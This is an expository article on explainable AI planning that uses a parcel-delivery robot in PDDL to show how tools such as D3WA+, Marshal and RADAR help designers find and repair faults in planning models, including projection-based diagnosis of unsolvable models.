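# Explanations that help a designer correct a planning model: from the model as written to the model as intended

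## What a planning model is and how a written one goes wrong

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner computes a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (Vallati and Chrpa, 2019) lists network security testing, urban traffic management, battery management and robot control among the uses of automated planning. The planner's only information about traffic or robots comes from a planning model, which is a formal description of the relevant facts, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. The model a designer writes often differs from the one they had in mind. The planner then returns a plan that nobody wanted, or no plan at all, and the designer has to find the faulty line.

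Explainable AI planning studies how to make a planner's results understandable to people. Most of this work assumes the model is correct and tries to correct the person's understanding. A smaller part uses explanations to help a designer correct the model.

### Facts, actions and plans

In classical planning, the simplest form, a fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the door is open". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and anything outside the set counts as false. A planning model M = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ consists of the facts F, the actions A, a starting state I and a goal G, where I and G are both subsets of F. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before it can happen, add effects add(a), which it makes true, and delete effects del(a), which it makes false. The action is applicable in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the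 state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Each action must be applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the final state must contain every goal fact. Π(M) is the set of all plans of M. If this set is empty, M is unsolvable.

Designers usually write models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* traces the language to the 1998 International Planning Competition, whose organisers wanted all competing planners to read the same input. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file contains the actions and serves a whole class of tasks, while the problem file contains the objects, starting state and goal of one task. Variables shorten the model. In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (2025), Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati give the example of m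 packages and n locations, where listing every possible package position takes m · n facts, but a single PDDL predicate, at(?p, ?l), covers them all. Before searching, a planner typically replaces the variables with every suitable object, a step called grounding.

### A parcel behind a locked door

A robot stands at A and must deliver a parcel at B. Between the two is a locked door. The starting state is {at-A}, the goal is {delivered}, and the designer has five actions in mind:

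| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-key | at-A | have-key | |
| unlock | at-A, have-key | door-open | |
| load | at-A | have-parcel | |
| move | at-A, door-open | at-B | at-A |
| drop | at-B, have-parcel | delivered | |

The sequence pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop is a plan. The first three actions add have-key, door-open and have-parcel to the starting state and delete nothing, so at-A still holds when move requires it. After move, the robot is at B with the parcel, and drop adds delivered. No shorter plan exists, because all five actions are necessary. Only drop adds delivered, and it requires at-B and have-parcel, which only move and load can add. Move requires door-open, which only unlock adds, and unlock requires the key. Load can come anywhere before move, so there are three five-step plans. There are also infinitely many longer plans, since the robot can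 pick up the key repeatedly.

Now suppose that the designer, while typing the unlock action, leaves out two things: the precondition have-key and the effect door-open. In PDDL the action should have been

```
(:action unlock
  :precondition (and (at-A) (have-key))
  :effect (door-open))
```

and the file instead contains

```
(:action unlock
  :precondition (at-A)
  :effect (and))
```

where the empty "and" means that the action changes nothing. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2020), in *D3WA+*, the paper that first framed this situation as a problem of explanation, call the model as written so far the revealed model, M. The model that the designer wanted to write they call the "mental model", M^H. Since the same term elsewhere means a person's beliefs about a robot, "intended model" is a safer name for it.

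The revealed model has no plan (Π(M) = ∅), although every line of the file is correct PDDL. From {at-A}, the robot can pick up the key, load the parcel, or perform the unlock action, which doesn't change the state. The four reachable states are therefore at-A alone, at-A with the key, at-A with the parcel, and at-A with both. None of them contains door-open, so move is never applicable, the robot never reaches B, and drop is never applicable either.

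### Why models come from human hands, and why experts still get them wrong

A model can also be learned from data instead of written. Bercher and colleagues note that learning often takes substantial training data, such as large numbers of recorded plans, and the builder of a new application may have none. Sreedharan and colleagues, who describe the chatbot design tool D3WA+, object to chatbots trained end to end on old conversations because the owner has no control over what they will do. With a written model, a designer can inspect the plans before anyone relies on them. Language models can now draft PDDL, but this only partly relieves the designer. In *ALPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of 24 new domains, nine language models produced mostly well-formed files, but the resulting plans rarely worked when checked against the true domains.

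Writing a model takes knowledge of both planning and the application, and few people have both. Vallati and Chrpa expect poor models to become more common as planning spreads, because some authors will know the application but not planning, while others will know planning but have a limited grasp of the application. Another cause they give is that designers who build up a model in a text editor change one part and forget that another part depends on it. The parcel designer made this kind of mistake. The move action relies on door-open, but the designer could write move without going back to look at unlock.

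Better editors help designers find some mistakes, but not all. In a user test reported in *MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), people who worked with syntax highlighting found 36 per cent more errors in a faulty domain file than people who worked without it. This implies that the people without highlighting were overlooking mistakes visible in the file. *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023) lists possible errors and tests well-known planners and editors on 56 flawed domains built around them. No single tool caught every error. The list separates violations of the language, such as an undefined predicate, from legal but suspicious constructions, such as a precondition that can never become true or a predicate that no action ever changes.

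In the revealed parcel model, a check for unchanging predicates would flag door-open, but it could only issue a warning, because many sound models contain facts that never change, such as which rooms adjoin. The missing have-key is harder to detect. A strict tool might report that the robot can collect a key that no action requires, but an unused key is not in itself an error, and the file does not record that the designer wanted the door locked.

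### Faults that remove plans and faults that admit them

According to Bercher and colleagues, an incorrect model can do damage by ruling out plans that would work in the real world or by admitting plans that fail there. In the extreme case, such a failure is a safety problem. Which kind of damage occurs depends on the kind of fault. In the table, each fault is added on its own to the intended parcel model.

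| Fault | Consequence | In the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing add effect | Removes wanted plans | Unlock does not open the door, and no plan remains |
| Missing starting fact | Removes wanted plans | Without at-A at the start, no action is applicable |
| Missing precondition | Admits unwanted plans | The robot opens the door without the key |
| Missing delete effect | Admits unwanted plans | Move leaves at-A true, so the robot can load the parcel after it has left A |
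| Goal too weak | Admits unwanted plans | With at-B as the goal, the robot may arrive without the parcel |
| Goal too strong | Removes wanted plans | With delivered and at-A as the goal, no plan exists, because no action leads back to A |

The pattern holds beyond this example. If we add a starting fact or an add effect to a model, or remove a delete effect, and run the same sequence of actions in the original and changed models, the changed model's state contains every fact in the original's at every step. Any action applicable in the original is therefore applicable in the changed model, and any sequence that reaches the goal in the original also reaches it in the changed model. Removing a precondition or a goal fact likewise only makes a requirement easier to meet. All these changes can add plans but never remove any, and the reverse changes have the opposite effect. This assumes that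 preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. Many planners also accept preconditions that require a fact to be false, and in those cases an extra fact can block an action.

Some faults slow the planner down without changing which plans are valid. Vallati and Chrpa constructed several, taking the role of an attacker who wants to slow a planner down unnoticed. One uses Gripper, a standard test domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. They copied the drop action and deleted the effect that puts the ball in the room. After this second drop, the ball is in no gripper and no room, so a goal that assigns every ball a place can never be reached. Because the correct drop is still in the file, all the original plans still work and no new ones appear, but the planner may explore many dead ends before it finds one. If the faulty version had replaced the correct one, it would have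 been an ordinary missing effect, and no ball could have been delivered to another room.

One fault can also hide another. The parcel designer made one mistake that removes plans and another that admits unintended ones, and the second can't be seen while the model has no plans at all. Restoring door-open alone makes the model solvable, but the shortest plan is then unlock, load, move, drop, in which the robot opens a locked door without a key.

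### When the listener's model is the one that changes

The idea of two differing models also arose in research on explaining plans. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) considered a person who watches a robot and finds its plan strange. Earlier systems justified the plan using the robot's own model, which is of little use to someone who has a different model in mind. They proposed explaining the plan by changing the person's model instead.

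Their small example concerns the Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. In the robot's model, the action move therefore has the preconditions hand-tucked and crouched, and the action tuck achieves both. To carry a block from one place to another, the robot plans four steps: pick-up, tuck, move, put-down. The person watching doesn't know about the risk. In that person's model, move has neither precondition and tuck only tucks the arm, so pick-up, move and put-down would be enough, and tucking looks like wasted effort.

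The two models differ in three conditions. The robot could report all three, but it only needs to report that move requires hand-tucked. Once the listener accepts this, the three-step plan no longer works and the robot's four-step plan is the best available. Neither of the other two differences would be enough alone. If the listener learned only that move requires crouched, the robot's plan would look worse than before, since in the listener's model tucking the arm does not lower the torso. If the listener learned only that tuck also lowers the torso, skipping tuck would still seem better.

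Chakraborti and colleagues call the general task model reconciliation. Each action has a cost, a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal in a model if no other plan in that model has a lower cost. Given a plan π that is optimal in the robot's model, the task is to find a set of edits that turns the listener's model L into a model L′ in which π is also optimal. Every edit must agree with the robot's model, so the robot cannot invent facts to justify its plan, and the preferred explanation is the one with the fewest edits. In practice the robot has to work with an estimate of L, since people don't think in PDDL, as Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) acknowledge in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

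There is some evidence that people explain in this way. In an empirical study of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) gave participants a map of a disaster site, a robot's route through it, and a teammate's outdated map, and asked them to justify the route by annotating the teammate's map. Twelve participants worked without a limit and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as possible and mostly marked only the differences needed to make the route optimal. The groups were small, and the instructions steered them towards correcting a map. Many participants added free-text remarks, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

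### Three audiences for an explanation

The person watching the Fetch is not the only one who may need an explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes the end user, who works with the system or has to live with its plans, from the domain designer, who writes the model, and the algorithm designer, who develops the planner. Each needs a different explanation of the same failure. Suppose the parcel robot stays at A. An algorithm designer wants to know whether the search was sound, and a picture of the search tree would show that all four states were explored and none was a goal. An end user waiting for the parcel can do nothing about the unlock action and mainly needs to know that no delivery is coming and why. The domain designer is the one who can repair the file, but neither of those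 explanations locates the fault in it.

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues mark model reconciliation as suitable for end users and "n/a" for domain designers. This is reasonable for the original version, which uses the system's model as the standard and tries to bring the listener's model closer to it. A designer's written model cannot be that standard while the designer is still looking for mistakes in it.

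Designers may also need more help than their role suggests. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, observe that people who debug an AI system are usually willing to learn how it works, so explanations for them can be harder to understand. But most of the chatbot designers D3WA+ was meant for came from outside planning. When their specification had a fault like the one in the parcel example, the original tool, D3WA, gave them only the message "no solution found".

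## Explanation that changes the model instead of the listener

A designer whose file produces no plan needs an explanation that leads to a better file. In *D3WA+*, Sreedharan and colleagues state this as a formal problem, which they call the explainable model acquisition setting. It consists of a pair ⟨M, M^H⟩, the revealed model and the intended model. A solution is a sequence of changes Δ = ⟨δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ⟩ to the revealed model, after which

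Π(δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(M)) …)) = Π(M^H).

Each δᵢ is one round of work on the file and contains one or more model edits. A model edit adds or removes a single condition, which can be a precondition, an effect, a starting fact or a goal fact. The parcel model has a solution in two rounds. The designer first adds the effect door-open to the unlock action, sees the robot open the door without a key, and then adds the precondition have-key.

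### Why success depends on plans

The equation compares the two models' plan sets, not their text. Designers write a model to obtain certain behaviour, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that there may be many ways to specify the same behaviour. If the parcel designer had called the fact way-clear instead of door-open, several lines of the file would differ, but the plans would not, because a plan lists actions, not facts. Adding door-open to the preconditions of drop would not change the plans either. The robot can only reach B through the open door, and no action closes it again, so the extra precondition never blocks anything. A comparison of the texts would still report it as an error.

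Plan equality requires both models to have the same actions. A designer who splits unlock into insert-key and turn-key gets a different plan set, even though the robot does the same thing. Plan equality also covers only one starting state and one goal, while a domain file usually serves many tasks. The extra precondition on drop is harmless when the robot starts at A, but if the robot starts at B with the parcel and the door is locked, the precondition prevents delivery. Sreedharan and colleagues' definition concerns a single task, but they remark that their discussion extends to all the plans a domain allows when the start or goal is left open. Comparing all those plans would catch this error.

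### Why the designer makes the edits

A program could search for edits that give the revealed parcel model a plan, and it would quickly find too many. It could add door-open to the effects of unlock or to the starting state. It could remove door-open from the preconditions of move. It could even add delivered to the starting state, so that the goal is true before the robot does anything. Each is a single edit that results in correct PDDL. Only the designer knows that the door starts locked and that the unlock action is supposed to open it.

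Sreedharan and colleagues give another reason for leaving the edits to the designer. A program that searches through possible models needs to be given in advance the facts and actions they can contain, but a designer who is still building the model may add new ones at any time. Their system therefore points out problems in the current model and does not suggest fixes.

The system can help the designer find an efficient Δ. The paper measures efficiency in two ways, by the total edit size, Σ|δᵢ|, where |δᵢ| is the number of conditions changed in round i, and by the number of rounds, |Δ|. In the two-round solution above, both are 2. The designer might instead add door-open to the starting state first, see that the robot ignores the lock, and in the second round remove that fact and make both correct edits. That also takes two rounds, but the total edit size is 4.

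In theory, one round is always enough, because a single round can contain any number of edits. The number of rounds matters only because people don't see all their mistakes at once. A system that shows the designer one small fault at a time may keep the total edit size low but require many rounds, while a fuller explanation could save rounds but take longer to read. Which approach helps more depends on the people using it. Sreedharan and colleagues leave evaluating the whole process to later research on user experience, so *D3WA+* has no data from real designers on either measure.

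### How this differs from model reconciliation

In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the system's role in D3WA+ as "flipped". The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues also places the tool within the reconciliation framework, despite its "n/a" for domain designers. Both problems have two models that disagree and a series of edits that brings them together, but they differ in almost everything else.

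| | Model reconciliation | Model acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Model that changes | The listener's | The revealed model |
| Model that sets the standard | The system's | The intended model |
| What the system knows | Its own model exactly, the listener's by estimate | The revealed model exactly, the intended model not at all |
| Who chooses the edits | The system | The designer |
| Which edits are allowed | Those that agree with the system's model | Any, including new facts and actions |
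| When it stops | When the system's plan is optimal in the listener's changed model | When the plan sets are equal |

Reconciliation and model acquisition differ most in practice in the information the system has. In reconciliation, the system has both models and can list every difference between them. To find the smallest explanation, it edits the listener's model one change at a time toward its own, testing after each change whether its plan has become optimal. In model acquisition, the system has only the revealed model, so it can't list the differences. It can only work out that model's consequences and show the designer the relevant ones.

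Model acquisition also has a stricter stopping rule than reconciliation. Reconciliation concerns one plan and can end while other differences between the models remain, and these may later undo the explanation. The person watching the Fetch robot accepted the plan after one correction, but would doubt it again if told only that move also requires a lowered torso. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define the minimally monotonic explanation, which no further true information can overturn. For the Fetch it takes two edits: tuck lowers the torso, and move requires it lowered. Model acquisition is stricter still, because it isn't finished while the two models disagree on even one plan.

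### Three questions a designer can ask

Two plan sets differ if either contains a plan that the other lacks, which gives two cases. An empty revealed plan set is best treated as a third case because the designer then has no plan to look at. Sreedharan and colleagues derive three questions from these cases, where π is a plan that the designer presents.

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Why is there no solution? | Π(M) = ∅, but Π(M^H) ≠ ∅ |
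| Why is this not a solution? | π ∈ Π(M^H), but π ∉ Π(M) |
| Why is this a solution? | π ∈ Π(M), but π ∉ Π(M^H) |

The parcel designer starts with the first question and, after restoring the effect door-open, has reason to ask the third. The second question would come up if the designer had put have-key on the wrong action, so that load required the key and unlock did not. The model would then have three five-step plans, the same number as the intended model, and two of them would be correct. But it would wrongly prevent the robot from loading the parcel before picking up the key, and wrongly allow it to unlock the door before picking up the key. If the planner returned one of the two correct plans, the designer would see nothing wrong and would not ask a question.

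The first two questions are closely related. An unsolvable model lacks every plan the designer wants, and the system can turn a question about one missing plan into a question about unsolvability. It builds a version of the model in which the robot must follow the plan the designer named. If that version has no solution, the system explains why, as it would for the first question.

The third question needs different treatment. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a system that chooses what to show by assuming that the designer's model is an abstract version of the written one, with some facts left out. Leaving out facts removes requirements, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simpler one. The assumption suits a designer who expects a plan that the written model rules out, because a simpler model may well allow it. It can't describe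 a designer who is surprised by an unwanted plan, because the simpler model would allow that plan too.

### Estimating or learning the model instead

A system could also try to infer the intended model from evidence. Bryce, Benton and Boldt (2016), in *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models*, built one called Marshal for users whose view of the task changes over time. In their example from the International Space Station, one task closes the valves of a nitrogen tank to check it, and another needs the valves open to use the nitrogen. The flight controllers knew that the two tasks must not overlap, but the operations planners' software lacked this constraint. Several plans happened to keep the tasks apart, but a later plan overlapped them and failed during execution.

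Marshal works with a set of candidate models. Each candidate records, for every action and fact, whether the fact is a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect of the action. Marshal then repeats a cycle:

1. It asks the user about one condition, preferring those that would best settle whether the latest plan works.
2. It receives an answer, a plan that the user marks as valid or invalid, or a new version of the model.
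3. It alters the candidates to allow for a change in the user's view.
4. It gives more weight to candidates that agree with the new evidence and draws the next set according to those weights.

In the space station example, a candidate model that requires nitrogen to be available before it is used would explain why the plan failed. Marshal could then add the missing precondition and ask the user to confirm it.

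Bryce and colleagues tested Marshal on four standard planning domains. In each, a simulated user changed its model six times, supplied 108 plans after every change, and answered up to three questions per plan. The methods that allowed for drift in the user's model were generally more accurate than the one that did not, and more answers never made the results worse. One of the drift methods had the largest error when its conditions were compared with those of the user's model, but it predicted which of 28 test plans were valid better than that error would suggest. This is some support for judging a model by its plans, since a model with many wrong conditions can still classify most plans correctly. The test included no human users, however, because Bryce and colleagues needed a written model to measure the error against, and they note that a real user's model "does not exist in any formal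 sense".

Marshal suits a model that is largely complete and needs upkeep. It sets up its space of possible actions and facts at the start and fills in the names as the user mentions them, which leaves some room for new ones. But it treats the user's answers as evidence of a view the user already holds. Sreedharan and colleagues reject this assumption for model acquisition, where the designer works out the model while writing it. The two approaches are compatible. A question from Marshal about whether unlock requires have-key might help the parcel designer, but it would be less useful to a designer who had not yet thought of including a key.

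Other methods learn a model from recorded behaviour. In *Domain Model Acquisition with Missing Information and Noisy Data*, Gregory, Lindsay and Porteous address recordings with gaps and errors. *Incremental Domain Model Acquisition with a Human in the Loop* starts from an empty model and relies on an expert to supply example plans and check others. It assumes that the expert already has an accurate model of the domain. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) starts from an incomplete model, looks for the fewest changes that make it fit the examples, and keeps every model that fits with that number of changes.

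Several candidate models can remain because successful examples don't show which conditions were necessary. A recording of pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop shows that the robot had the key when it unlocked the door, but not that it needed the key. A model in which unlock works without the key also fits the recording. A failed attempt to unlock the door without the key would rule out that model.

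### When either side may be wrong

In both reconciliation and acquisition, one model is the standard from the start. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016) introduced RADAR, which fits neither pattern. RADAR helps a person make a plan, for instance by warning that the plan can't succeed or that a resource is lacking, and the person can ignore its advice. A later version explains its suggestions by model reconciliation but lets the user reject any part of the explanation.

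Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a commander planning how to fight a fire in the city of Tempe. RADAR's plan contains steps to notify the fire chief, and the commander asks why. RADAR reports two differences between its own model and its estimate of the commander's. In its model, deploying large fire engines and deploying rescuers both require the chief to have been notified. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines. RADAR then changes its own model and computes a new plan. When the commander asks for an explanation of that plan, RADAR has no relevant differences left to report.

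RADAR's model may well be the one that is wrong, because RADAR can collect information automatically from outside sources, and its model may then depart from the version the commander approved. A rejection lets the commander correct one condition without editing the model or arguing about the whole plan. But RADAR shows only the differences that matter for the current plan, so it doesn't mention a wrong condition that has no bearing on that plan. If the commander's model and RADAR's share a mistake, there is no difference to report. RADAR also accepts the commander's rejection even when the commander is wrong.

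RADAR is useful to a designer mainly as an example of how to split up a disagreement. It depends on a fairly complete model and a good estimate of the user's model, and a designer with a half-written file has neither.

### Whether there is an intended model to reach

The formal definition treats M^H as a complete model that exists before the work begins. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in a footnote that this target model doesn't exist until the designer reaches it, so they describe the designer's "mistakes" in hindsight. Before that point, neither the designer nor the tool has access to the target model, and the designer keeps working until satisfied.

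This concession is serious because, if M^H does not exist yet, Π(M) cannot be compared with Π(M^H), and there is no gap for an explanation to close. Defining M^H afterwards as whatever model the designer finally accepts is worse, because every finished model would then be correct. A tired designer who restores door-open, gets a four-step plan and stops there would have succeeded, even though the robot goes through a locked door without a key.

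The best reply is to ask for less than a complete model. The parcel designer may not have every condition in mind but has firm views about some plans. A plan that picks up the key, unlocks the door and delivers the parcel must work, so it is positive, while any plan that opens the door without the key must not work, so it is negative. There is a gap whenever Π(M) lacks a positive plan or contains a negative one. The three questions stay the same, because the second and third concern only plans that the designer presents, and the first requires only that the designer believes some plan should exist. Equality of plan sets then describes an ideal case in which the designer has judged every plan, which is impossible for a model with infinitely many.

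On this view the tired designer did leave an error in the file, because they would have rejected the plan if they had looked at it more closely. But a tool can't check what a designer would have rejected, and for some plans there may be no answer to whether they would have rejected it. For example, the parcel designer has probably never considered whether the robot may pick up the key twice. Two files that differ only on that point are equally good until the designer decides, so there may be several intended models.

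### When an explanation changes the intention

Explanations can also make designers reconsider their decisions. *RADAR-X*, an extension of RADAR, relies on this. The user proposes part of a plan, and the system treats the proposal as a sign of unstated preferences. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, if the proposal is impossible, the system first explains why. It can then offer a plan that keeps as much of the proposal as possible or let the user choose among several such reduced versions of the proposal. It can also show the smallest sets of actions that can't occur together and ask the user to give up an action.

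Suppose the parcel designer wants the robot to deliver the parcel and then go back for the key. This is impossible in the current model because no action leads from B to A. A system like RADAR-X would prompt the designer to remove the conflict by dropping one of the two actions, which changes the intention. The designer could instead change the model by adding an action that takes the robot back. Changing the intention makes sense for *RADAR-X* (2020) because it was built for fields such as naval and space missions, where a specified model already exists.

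The formal definition does not allow such a change, because M^H stays the same throughout Δ. Bryce and colleagues give the user's model a time index, and M^H could have one too. But then a shrinking gap would no longer prove that the file has improved, because the gap also shrinks when the designer drops a requirement so that M^H matches the file. In that case the process is again model reconciliation, with the designer as the listener.

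People may be quite willing to be persuaded this way. Sreedharan and colleagues had 27 participants judge a robot's routes using maps that could differ from the robot's, and offered corrections to those maps as explanations. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most of the 27 strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the corrections always matched the robot's map, and none of the routes were unworkable, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed if the robot had been wrong. A designer has to notice such errors, because the model behind the explanation is the one being repaired.

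The designer may still be right to change their mind. If the real robot cannot drive back, the designer has learned something important about the task. If it can, the model is only missing an action. The explanation "The robot cannot return to A" does not distinguish between these cases, so it may lead the designer to give up a reasonable requirement. "No action in the current file leads back to A" is just as short, and it leaves open the option of adding one.

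## When the planner finds no plan

A designer who gets an unwanted plan can read it action by action to find where the robot does something wrong. If the planner finds no plan, every sequence of actions fails somewhere, and the designer has only the message "no solution found", which does not point to any line of the file. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) remark in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* that such situations can be the hardest to understand or debug.

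A planner may report no plan because it has ruled out every reachable state, which proves the model unsolvable, or because it has run out of time, in which case the model may still be sound. It makes sense to look for a fault in the model only after the planner has proved it unsolvable.

For the parcel task, the proof is a list of four states. A task with 30 independent facts can have over a billion states, too many for a designer to read through. In *D3WA+*, Sreedharan and colleagues instead give the designer a much smaller model that also has no plan, a plan that almost works, and a fact that the robot needs but can't make true.

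### Leaving facts out

The smaller model comes from abstraction by projection, which deletes chosen facts everywhere they occur. D3WA+ always keeps the goal facts, since the empty plan would solve a model without a goal. Let the kept set K contain the non-goal facts that remain, and let V = K ∪ G. The projected model M_K has the starting state I ∩ V and the goal G. It has the same actions as M, but each action a has the preconditions pre(a) ∩ V, the add effects add(a) ∩ V and the delete effects del(a) ∩ V.

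Projection never removes a plan. Suppose that the plan a₁, …, aₙ takes M through the states s₀, …, sₙ. The same actions take M_K through s₀ ∩ V, …, sₙ ∩ V. This is true at the start because s₀ = I. If it is true before action aᵢ, then aᵢ is applicable in M_K as well, because pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ implies pre(aᵢ) ∩ V ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ ∩ V. The next state is

((sᵢ₋₁ ∩ V) \ (del(aᵢ) ∩ V)) ∪ (add(aᵢ) ∩ V) = ((sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)) ∩ V = sᵢ ∩ V.

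The plan's last state, sₙ, and V both contain G, so sₙ ∩ V does too. Therefore Π(M) ⊆ Π(M_K). *Computing Minimal Unsolvable and Maximal Solvable Abstractions of Planning Problems* (Welt, Santos Teixeira and Glimm, 2023) gives essentially this proof. The proof also covers preconditions that require a fact to be false, because the two models agree on all the kept facts at every step.

So if M_K has no plan, neither does M. This remains true however the designer edits M. If the designer edits only conditions on deleted facts, M_K does not change, and M remains unsolvable. Every successful correction must therefore change something the designer can see in M_K.

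### The smallest model that still fails

The diagnosis starts by finding the smallest kept set K for which M_K has no plan. In the parcel task, K = {door-open, at-B}. The revealed model has 14 conditions, counting every precondition, effect, starting fact and goal fact. Five remain after projection: the goal fact (delivered) and the four in this table.

| Action | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| move | door-open | at-B |
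| drop | at-B | delivered |

The starting state is empty, and the other three actions no longer need or change anything. The designer can see at once why planning fails, because drop needs the robot to be at B, move needs the door to be open, and nothing opens the door.

No smaller set works, because every unsolvable projection must keep both at-B and door-open. If K lacks at-B, drop requires at most the parcel, so (load, drop) is a plan. If K lacks door-open, move requires at most at-A, so (load, move, drop) is a plan.

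The small model narrows the correction to edits that involve door-open, at-B or delivered. Edits that concern only at-A, have-key or have-parcel can't help, and these include adding the missing precondition have-key to the unlock action.

Finding the smallest set can take a long time because the planner has to check whether a plan exists for each set it tests. With five non-goal facts there are 32 possible kept sets, and with 30 there are over a billion. A search that starts with the smallest sets stops early if the answer is small. In D3WA+'s chatbot tests, the answer never had more than two non-goal facts. In the parcel task, this search tests at most 16 sets.

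Welt and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation. It starts with all the facts and tries deleting them one at a time. If the model is still unsolvable without a fact, the method leaves that fact out. Otherwise, it puts the fact back. The parcel task takes five tests, one for each non-goal fact, and ends with the same two facts. The resulting set is always minimal, meaning that removing any further fact lets the planner find a plan. But it isn't always the smallest possible set, because the result can depend on the deletion order.

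### A plan that almost works

A designer looking at the small model may still not see how the robot could have delivered the parcel. The small model has no plans, so it can't provide an example. A much simpler model would have plans, but poor ones. If only the goal is kept, the parcel task has a one-step plan, "drop", in which the robot delivers the parcel without having picked it up or gone to the destination.

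D3WA+ therefore looks for the largest kept set that allows a plan, so that the plan respects as many facts as possible. It then runs this plan in the full model and shows the designer where it fails. A plan validator such as VAL, which executes a plan step by step and checks every precondition, can find the failing step.

In the parcel task, deleting either door-open or at-B is enough for the planner to find a plan. Without door-open, the shortest plan is load, move, drop. In the full model, this plan fails at move because the door is not open. Without at-B, the shortest plan is load, drop. In the full model, this plan fails at drop because the robot is not at B.

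Both projections keep four of the five non-goal facts, so they tie for largest, but the first failure is more helpful. A designer who reads that move failed because the door was closed will ask what was supposed to open it and look at the unlock action. If the explanation is instead that drop failed because the robot was not at B, the designer will probably think the plan left out a move, and won't learn why the planner couldn't add one.

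*D3WA+* has no rule for breaking such ties. Counting how far each plan gets would not help here, since both fail at their second action. A better rule might be to prefer a plan that fails because it needs a fact that no action adds. Move lists at-B as an effect, but no action in the revealed model adds door-open.

The search for the largest set can also be long. Sreedharan and colleagues shorten it by starting with all the facts outside the smallest failing set, which they found in the first step, and deleting more only if there is still no plan. Often they need to delete nothing more. Every unsolvable projection contains at least one minimal failing set, so if there is only one such set, deleting all its facts must restore a plan.

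In the parcel task, however, the shortcut deletes both door-open and at-B, and the resulting plan is load, drop. The shortcut never puts a fact from the failing set back, so it can't find the more helpful plan. When there is only one minimal failing set, deleting any single fact in it is enough. A tool could therefore try deleting each fact on its own, which takes two tests here, and choose among the resulting plans.

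### A fact the robot needs and can't make true

The third step names a landmark, which is a fact or condition that every plan must make true at some point. In a model with no plans, every fact is trivially a landmark, because there is no plan that lacks it. Finding a useful landmark therefore requires comparing the model with one that has plans.

D3WA+ makes the comparison at the point where the last plan disappears. Suppose a projection with the kept set K has a plan, but adding one more fact f leaves it with none. The system then ignores all delete effects, so a fact stays true once an action makes it true. This version, called the delete relaxation, is easy to solve. The system applies every action it can, collects the facts that become true, and repeats until no new facts appear.

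If the goal is still unreachable, f must be the cause. Putting f back into a model without delete effects can only restore preconditions on f and effects that add f. Every plan that existed before f was put back must therefore have contained an action that needs f, and no action can supply it. To confirm this, the system adds f to the starting state. If the goal is now reachable, f is the missing landmark. If it isn't, and the model allows preconditions that require a fact to be false, the missing landmark is that f must be false.

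For the parcel task, let K = {at-B} and f = door-open. With at-B alone, the plan is move, then drop. When door-open is included too, no new fact can become true. If the door were open at the start, move would add at-B and drop would add delivered, so the landmark is door-open.

The result depends on which fact comes last. If K = {door-open} and f = at-B, the test identifies at-B, which is also necessary and unreachable but less informative. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that in cases like this their test can't use the order of the landmarks to find the earlier one. Running the test on both facts would show which comes first here. If the door is open, the robot can reach B, but putting the robot at B doesn't open the door, so door-open is the earlier obstacle.

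When the goal is reachable if delete effects are ignored, its facts may be achievable separately but not together. This happens in the intended parcel model when the goal is too strong, requiring both delivered and at-A. The smallest model that still fails keeps only at-B and the two goal facts. The failure occurs because move deletes at-A, so no single missing fact explains it.

### Explaining a failure to someone who expected a plan

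*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* introduced this kind of diagnosis to help end users. Its opening example is a taxi service that refuses to send one car for four people. The explanation is that carrying at least three passengers is a necessary subgoal, but new city regulations limit a taxi to two. Subgoals seemed a natural choice because psychological research suggests that people divide sequential problems into subgoals to solve them.

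How much the user understands is unknown, so the system arranges the possible projections in a lattice. The full model is at the bottom, and each step up deletes one more fact. The user's understanding corresponds to some model in the lattice, and since the user expected a plan, that model must have one. The system starts from the most abstract models that have plans and searches for the lowest-weight set of facts that leaves none of them with a plan when added. Adding the same facts to a more detailed model can't restore a plan, so the explanation works wherever the user's model lies in the lattice.

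To find the subgoal, the system goes one level up from the unsolvable model, to a model that has plans, and extracts landmarks in the order in which plans must reach them. It then looks for the first landmark that the robot cannot reach in the unsolvable model. Each test must take the earlier landmarks into account, because the robot might reach a later one only by skipping an earlier one. Sreedharan and colleagues add facts to the model that record which landmarks the robot has reached and in what order, so that an ordinary planner can run each test. If every landmark is reachable, the system names the goal itself.

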